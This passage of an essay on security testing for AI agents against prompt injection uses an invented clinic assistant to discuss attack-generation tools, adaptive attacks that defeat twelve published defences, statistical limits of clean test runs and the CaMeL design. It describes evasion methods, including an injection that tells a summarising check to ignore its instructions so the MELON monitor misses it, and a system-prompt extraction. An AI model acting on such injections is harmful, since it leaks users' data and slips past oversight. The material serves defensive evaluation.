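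| Model and training | PISmith's attacks | RL-Hammer's attacks | New tool's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, rewards | 19 | 11 | 8 |
| Llama-8B, rewards | 11 | 10 | 4 |
| Llama-8B, imitation | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 5 | 6 | 1 |

PISmith's collection was larger for both models but gave the worse result in three of the four rows. He et al. think the tools got stuck on a few techniques, such as telling the agent it has already finished the user's task. Both tools reward variety but measure it by wording. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that their tool met this requirement by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

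To check this explanation, He and colleagues had a model sort the attacks by technique. A second model scored, from 0 to 1, how well the techniques found so far explained attacks of a kind the tools had not produced. For Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.2 and PISmith's stopped improving early, while the new tool's eventually reached about 0.6.

A large collection of attacks does no harm in itself. The new tool found 8,299 working attacks on Qwen3-4B, more than either of the two tools it was compared with, and the agents trained on those attacks did best.

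The evidence comparing PISmith and RL-Hammer is fairly weak. They differ by only one or two tasks in three of the four rows, and the gap in the fourth, 19 against 11, could be luck. If both copies were equally easy to hijack and the tasks were independent, a gap of eight or more would occur roughly one time in ten. The researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against an undefended Qwen3-4B, so the results come from a stress test of known weak spots and are not typical rates. They used only 40 because running both rewriting attacks on all 420 of their AgentDojo tasks could have taken 209,160 runs for each defence. The model that rewrote the attacks was small, and a stronger one might have hijacked more tasks. Nobody compared the technique scores with human judgements, and the researchers do not claim that narrow coverage is the only cause of the gap.

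The study also concerns training an agent, not testing one. Still, Zorz (2026) draws a sensible lesson for buyers in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*. When a vendor says its agent has faced thousands of successful attacks, they should ask how many were really the same attack. A hundred rewordings of one attack would add very little to the clinic's own suite, so the clinic can sort its letters by technique and report a result for each. For example, one letter might claim that the assistant has finished the patient's request, and another might disguise its instruction as an item on a to-do list.

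### Including legitimate use

A message function that never sent anything would pass every attack test, so the last two rows of the clinic's direct test require messages to arrive. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* warns that teams without good tests can get stuck in a loop where fixing one failure creates others. An overcautious repair can easily start such a loop.

He et al. tested PromptGuard, a classifier that looks for injections in what an agent reads. Their set-up removed the whole of any document or tool result that PromptGuard flagged. Against one kind of attack on Qwen3-4B, this cut the attacker's success rate from 46.19 to 0.24 per cent. But the agent finished only 16.19 per cent of its users' tasks during those attacks, compared with 31.90 per cent with no defence.

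When there was no attack, the agent with PromptGuard completed 63.92 per cent of its tasks, slightly more than the undefended agent's 61.86 per cent. PromptGuard would therefore have scored very well on both attacks and ordinary use in a suite that tested them separately. The problem appeared only in tests of whether the agent could still do its job during an attack.

The clinic can test this by having the made-up patient ask for a summary of the planted letter to be sent to her own address. The run passes if the summary reaches her, contains the real appointment date from the letter and goes to nobody else. With the recipient check alone, some runs will fail, because the function rejects the whole call whenever the model adds the outside address, and the patient receives nothing. Rule 2 holds, but she may miss her appointment. The product team's instruction should make these failures much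 rarer, so the clinic has good reason to adopt both repairs.

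## What a passing test suite shows about an application's security

The invented clinic has made both repairs, the recipient check and the new instruction to the model. The testers plant 30 different letters and run each one ten times, and nothing arrives in the outside mailbox. The clinic's director asks whether the assistant is now secure.

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said around 1970 that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. The 300 clean runs support only the claim that the controls blocked the attempts tested, in this version and configuration, according to the checks used.

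### From "the tests passed" to "the application is secure"

To conclude from that claim that the application is secure, the clinic would have to assume that the controls it didn't test also work. The 300 runs tested Rule 2, but they did not test whether the database query returns only the right patient's records. SC Media argues in an advisory that testing programmes hide such gaps by sorting their results by type of attack. An auditor who reads that an application passed its prompt injection tests cannot tell whether anyone tested the permissions on retrieval. SC Media recommends listing each control separately, with its tests, results and evidence.

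The advisory mainly criticises organisations for mistaking good behaviour by the model for enforcement by the system. A model may decline to use a tool that the configuration allows, and the tester then records a pass for a restriction that doesn't exist. SC Media recommends simulating a model that cooperates with the forbidden request and checking that the system still blocks the request. The clinic did this by sending calls straight to the message function. In the 300 runs of the whole assistant, the model wrote a call with an outside address only eight times, so the other 292 runs did not test the function.

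A control may also hold on the routes the clinic tested and fail on others. In *The Devil is in the Context*, Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) classify prompt injections along nine dimensions with two categories each. For example, an instruction may arrive whole or in pieces, and it may take effect always or only under some condition. They applied this scheme to nine public benchmarks and found that most covered only a small part of the range. Even together, the benchmarks left 13 per cent of the possible pairs of categories untested, or about 19 of 144. When Chang and colleagues generated variants of 40 AgentDojo cases, some attacks succeeded that had failed in their original form. Each of the clinic's 30 letters contains a complete instruction, so they don't test whether the control holds when an instruction is split between two letters that look harmless separately.

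Some attacks are missing because nobody has thought of them yet. NVISO's *Why the pentesting playbook doesn’t fit* tells of a team that launched a chatbot with one rule, never to reveal its system prompt. The team had tested it against known jailbreaks. Two days after launch, a user got the prompt out with a variation on role confusion that the suite did not contain. (Microsoft would not call this a vulnerability, but it broke the team's own rule.)

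The checks themselves can also be wrong, separately from any errors by judges. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) tested a program that approves or rejects an agent's actions before they run, and listed the measurement mistakes. Some hostile inputs never reached the agent. One script never ran, and a missing setting led to a "path not found" error. Each mistake at first produced a plausible but wrong figure.

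The live application may differ from the one under test. Jing estimated some results by modelling how the sandbox, an isolated area that limits what a program can touch, would behave. Rerunning 66 hostile inputs against the real sandbox gave almost the same success rate, 7.6 per cent instead of 7.7, but the two methods disagreed substantially about individual cases. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) ran its main experiment on local models at temperature zero to make it repeatable, but some of its results still did not reproduce in a later environment. The clinic tests on a server with little traffic, so it would probably miss a fault like the one that mixed up ChatGPT users' data in 2023.

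Finally, the application changes after it is tested. SC Media describes a retrieval system that passed its tests six months ago and has since gained three document repositories and two connections to outside services, none of which the old result covers.

### The arithmetic of zero failures

The director might settle for a number. Suppose every run has the same chance *p* of a breach and the runs are independent. The chance of *n* clean runs in a row is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance exactly 5 per cent:

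*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so for more than about 30 runs the bound is close to 3/*n*.

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Even at best, then, 300 clean runs are consistent with a breach rate of 1 per cent. At that rate, an attacker whose letter came up in a hundred patients' sessions would have a 63 per cent chance of receiving at least one message. The first row applies to the message function, which refused all eight forbidden requests that the model happened to write. Without other evidence about the function, the clinic could not rule out that it lets through almost a third of such requests.

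The 1 per cent bound also holds only if the 300 runs are independent, and ten runs of the same letter may not be. If each letter either always works or never does, the 300 runs count as only 30, and the bound is 9.5 per cent. If runs of the same letter are only partly correlated, the bound lies between the two. The usual correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of runs per letter and *ρ* is the correlation between them. With *ρ* at 0.25, the clinic's 300 runs count as about 92 independent runs, and the bound is 3.2 per cent. The clinic cannot estimate *ρ* from its results, because every run came out the same.

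*Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) corrects this mistake in its earlier drafts. An outcome occurred in none of 141 trials, and the drafts gave an upper bound of 2.65 per cent on its rate (from the Wilson interval, which is slightly more cautious here than the formula above). But the trials came from only nine configurations, four of which supplied 118 of them. Counting each configuration once raises the bound to about 30 per cent. The study had planned for at least ten configurations and a bound of no more than 20 per cent, but ten configurations without the outcome give a bound of about 28 per cent. It would have needed 16 to meet the 20 per cent limit.

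The bound applies only to future inputs drawn at random from the same pool as the tested ones. An attacker chooses inputs deliberately, and more runs do not solve that problem. Suppose the message function skipped its check whenever the list of recipients contained a blank entry. The clinic could send it 3,000 ordinary calls, none with a blank entry, and correctly conclude that it fails on fewer than 0.1 per cent of such calls. An attacker who discovered the fault would put a blank entry in every call and succeed every time.

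### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., October 2025) showed how much a defence's test results depend on whether the attacks are adapted to it. Fourteen researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original tests of most of these defences had found attack success rates near zero, using fixed lists of attacks or automated attacks that weren't designed for the specific defence. The researchers used *adaptive attacks*, which the attacker revises in response to the defence.

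All the attacks followed the same loop, in which the attacker proposed some candidate texts, scored them against the defended model, kept the best and used them to write the next batch. The researchers ran this loop in four ways. The first used the model's internal numbers to calculate which changes of wording would help. The second used reinforcement learning to train a model to write attacks, and the third had a model mutate the most promising attacks. The fourth was an online competition with over 500 human participants. For each defence, the team picked a method it expected to work and checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure they did not exploit flaws in the scoring.

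| How the defence works | Defence | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Rewords or marks up the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Over 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Trains the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Filters text with a separate classifier | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Over 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Runs a hidden check on the model | MELON | 95% |
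| | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |

Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2 per cent of the time against MetaSecAlign.

MELON checks for injections by running the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a harmless one to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool calls anyway, they probably came from an injection, and MELON raises an alarm. An attack developed without knowledge of this check succeeded 76 per cent of the time. Given information about how MELON worked, the attacking model adapted by adding a note asking any system that was only summarising the text to ignore the instructions. The second run then showed no sign of the injection, and the success rate rose to 95 per cent.

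These are worst-case figures. The researchers put no tight limit on computing power, and against the filters they let the attacker see the classifier's confidence scores, which an outsider would rarely get. They also tested each defence on the benchmark it came with, so the rates cannot be used to rank the defences. But human participants with less information, taken together, succeeded in every scenario in a subset where the automated search succeeded in 69 per cent. Nasr and colleagues, whose paper was later included in the 2026 USENIX Security programme, reach a conclusion close to Dijkstra's, that testers cannot prove a defence robust and can only show that very hard attempts to break it have failed.

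### Replies and replications in 2026

In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) call that study a valuable stress test but object that its attacks were often partly manual, which makes them hard to reproduce or run at scale. Their attacker is automatic and learns only whether each injection worked. Someone who sent letters to the clinic could learn about as much by watching his own mailbox. In each of six rounds, a language model reviews the previous attempts, guesses what kind of defence it faces and writes a new injection.

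That was enough to undo much of the apparent protection. For an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, PIGuard stopped every fixed attack, but adaptive attacks succeeded 28.0 per cent of the time. Against another filter, DataFilter, the success rate rose from 12.6 per cent for fixed attacks to 33.4 per cent for adaptive ones. PIGuard's 28 per cent does not contradict the 71 per cent that Nasr and colleagues measured, because the attackers had different information and budgets, and neither figure means much without a description of the attacker.

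The result also depends on the model. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, adaptive attacks got past PIGuard only 4.6 per cent of the time. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the fixed attack worked in only 0.3 per cent of cases with no defence, so any defence would have looked effective in that test.

Ma and colleagues also found that attacks worked better when the user left more to the agent. With PIGuard in place, adaptive attacks succeeded 17.3 per cent of the time when the user spelled out the whole task and 54.2 per cent when the user told the agent to do whatever a document said. The clinic has never tested the second kind of request. The made-up patient in its suite always asks what the hospital letter means, but a real patient might well write "please do what the hospital wants".

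Other studies also found that adaptive attacks succeed more often than fixed ones. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested several defences for the small model Qwen3-4B and averaged the success rates of the most successful attack on each. The average was 21.7 per cent for fixed attacks and 41.8 per cent for adaptive ones. On a Llama model the gap was smaller, at 11.5 percentage points. *PIArena* (2026) found adaptive attacks significantly more successful against nearly all the defences it tested. In the workshop paper *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, AI coding assistants read the code of three defences, including MELON and Data Sentinel, and wrote attacks that raised success rates by up to 50 to 60 per cent.

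According to *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), fixed tests have become less informative for the strongest models because nearly all of those models have passed them since autumn 2025. A clinic that buys a leading model and runs an old public benchmark will probably see a very good score, even if its own controls are weak.

However, attackers who can't practise on the real target are at a serious disadvantage when adapting their attacks. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* reports that injections developed on small open models did not carry over to GPT-5, and that even attacks developed against GPT-5 itself succeeded only about 5 per cent of the time. The clinic should not count on attackers lacking access, because anyone who can register as a patient and have a letter added to his own record can practise on its system.

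### Controls simple enough to prove

All 12 defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* depend on how some model responds to text, but a control in ordinary code may not. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine configurations with more than 20,000 attacks, using an attacker built to revise its approach over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. A filter in the application's code, which checked each response before the user received it, leaked no secrets in 15,000 attacks.

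The formula above would give a bound of 0.02 per cent for 15,000 clean runs, but the attacks were derived from one another, so they were far from independent. The filter's code may be better evidence than the number of clean runs, because a reader can work out from it how the filter handles responses that nobody has tried.

The clinic's message function is a good candidate for this. After the repair, it checks each recipient in turn, refuses to send as soon as it finds an address that is not on file, and sends the message only after checking them all. So if it sends anything, every recipient was on file. This argument holds for lists of any length and any text in the letter, including attacks nobody has invented yet. Dijkstra wanted programmers to rely on this kind of reasoning instead of adding more tests.

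Tests can then confirm that the code behaves as the argument says. Suppose the function also rejects any call with more than ten recipients. Each recipient is either on file or not, so there are 2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024 = 2,046 possible patterns. The clinic can test them all, and messages should go out only for the ten patterns in which every address is on file. This comes close to showing the absence of a bug, but it assumes that the function treats all outside addresses alike, so someone still has to read the code. For example, these tests would miss a special rule for blank entries that a person reading the code would easily see.

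However, the argument covers only the function. If another part of the application can also send mail, or if the mail server interprets an address differently from the function, a message may still reach a stranger. Reading code can also miss defects. Jing's approval program had four that design review missed and Jing found by running tests. For example, an early version checked the description of an action but not the file that would run, so an agent could get approval, swap the file and run something else. The preprint describes one person's work on one system, but it is a reasonable warning against trusting a review that nobody has backed up with tests.

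### CaMeL: enforcing rules on a whole agent

The message function is easy to reason about because it does so little. It is harder to tell whether a whole agent can have similar guarantees. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) say in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that recent work has converged on enforcing security outside the model. A prominent example is CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025).

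CaMeL builds on Simon Willison's idea of using two models, as Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, explain. At the invented clinic, it would handle the request "send a summary of the hospital letter to my address" roughly like this:

1. A *privileged* model receives the patient's request but never the letter. It writes a short program: fetch the letter, have it summarised, look up the patient's address, send the summary there.
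2. A *quarantined* model reads the letter and returns a summary. It has no tools.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and records where each value came from.
4. Before the message goes out, a policy checks those records. Here it would require the recipient to come from the patient's file.

A planted instruction reaches only the quarantined model. It can make the summary wrong, for example by changing the appointment date, but it cannot add a step to the program or change the recipient. Rewording the instruction does not get around these limits, because neither the interpreter nor the policy depends on recognising an attack.

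CaMeL was the most effective of the ten defences that Ma and colleagues tested, but on four of the five models it also caused the largest drop in ordinary tasks completed. Garby and colleagues report that turning on the policy checks halves the number of AgentDojo banking tasks CaMeL completes. Someone also has to write the policies. *Beyond Instruction Override* had to specify a policy for each action in its tests and decide which fields in each tool's output to trust. A mistake in that work would give CaMeL the wrong rule to enforce. CaMeL also prevents the assistant from doing whatever the letter says, even when the patient wants it to.

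CaMeL also lacks a proof that its tracking is complete, and its developers call such a proof a crucial direction for further work. Garby and colleagues found two leaks. In one, a program stores a value that reveals whether an account balance is high. CaMeL should mark the value as secret, but it does so only in branches of the program that run, and a skipped branch can reveal just as much. The other leak is in the code around the interpreter, which tries again after a policy blocks something. Whether the block happened reveals one bit, and with enough repetitions an attacker could recover a whole secret.

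Garby and colleagues had reason to look for faults in CaMeL because they have a rival design, but both leaks follow from the way CaMeL works. They proved their own design correct with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. On the banking tasks, their agent resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. The two exceptions illustrate that a theorem covers only the property it states. Their theorem concerns which data may influence which results, and a benchmark may count other things as a successful attack.

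### An assurance statement for the clinic

The clinic's testers cannot honestly tell the director that the assistant is secure. They can sign a statement like the one below. The statement and its figures are invented.

| Part | Invented assurance statement for the patient assistant |
|---|---|
| Version | Release 4.3, with the model version, system prompt, settings and single tool named in the attached record |
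| Rule 2, message function alone | Tested with all 2,046 patterns of up to ten recipients. It sent the ten permitted messages and refused the rest. Two engineers read the code |
| Rule 2, whole assistant | 30 letters, ten runs each. No message reached an outside address. The model requested one in 8 runs, and the function refused. Upper bound on the breach rate: 9.5 per cent, for letters like these |
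| Rule 1, retrieval query | 400 questions from made-up patients' accounts. The database log is complete and contains no passage from another patient's record |
| "Do not offer diagnoses" | 11 diagnoses in 1,000 runs, against a limit of 20. This instruction depends on the model and will sometimes fail |
| Legitimate use | With a planted letter in the record, the patient received the summary she asked for in 39 of 40 runs |
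| Not tested | Heavy traffic; instructions split between letters or hidden in images; patients who tell the assistant to do what a letter says; attackers who revise their letters over several weeks; the model supplier's servers |
| Assumptions | No other code can send messages. The mail server delivers only to the addresses it receives from the function. The addresses on file are correct |
| Lapses | After 90 days; after any change to the model, prompt, tools, query, message function or sources of documents; or as soon as the live logs show a message to an address that was not on file |

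Although no message got out, the 9.5 per cent may alarm the director. The figure is that high because 30 letters are a small sample, and the row above it is a better reason for confidence in Rule 2. The testers should not replace the 9.5 per cent with 1 per cent just because it looks better.

A change may invalidate only part of the statement. If the supplier replaces the model, the clinic has to repeat the tests of the whole assistant, the diagnoses and legitimate use, but the result for the message function still holds because that test did not involve a model. If the clinic added a tool for updating patients' addresses, that result would no longer be enough, because a planted letter might then cause the assistant to change the file.
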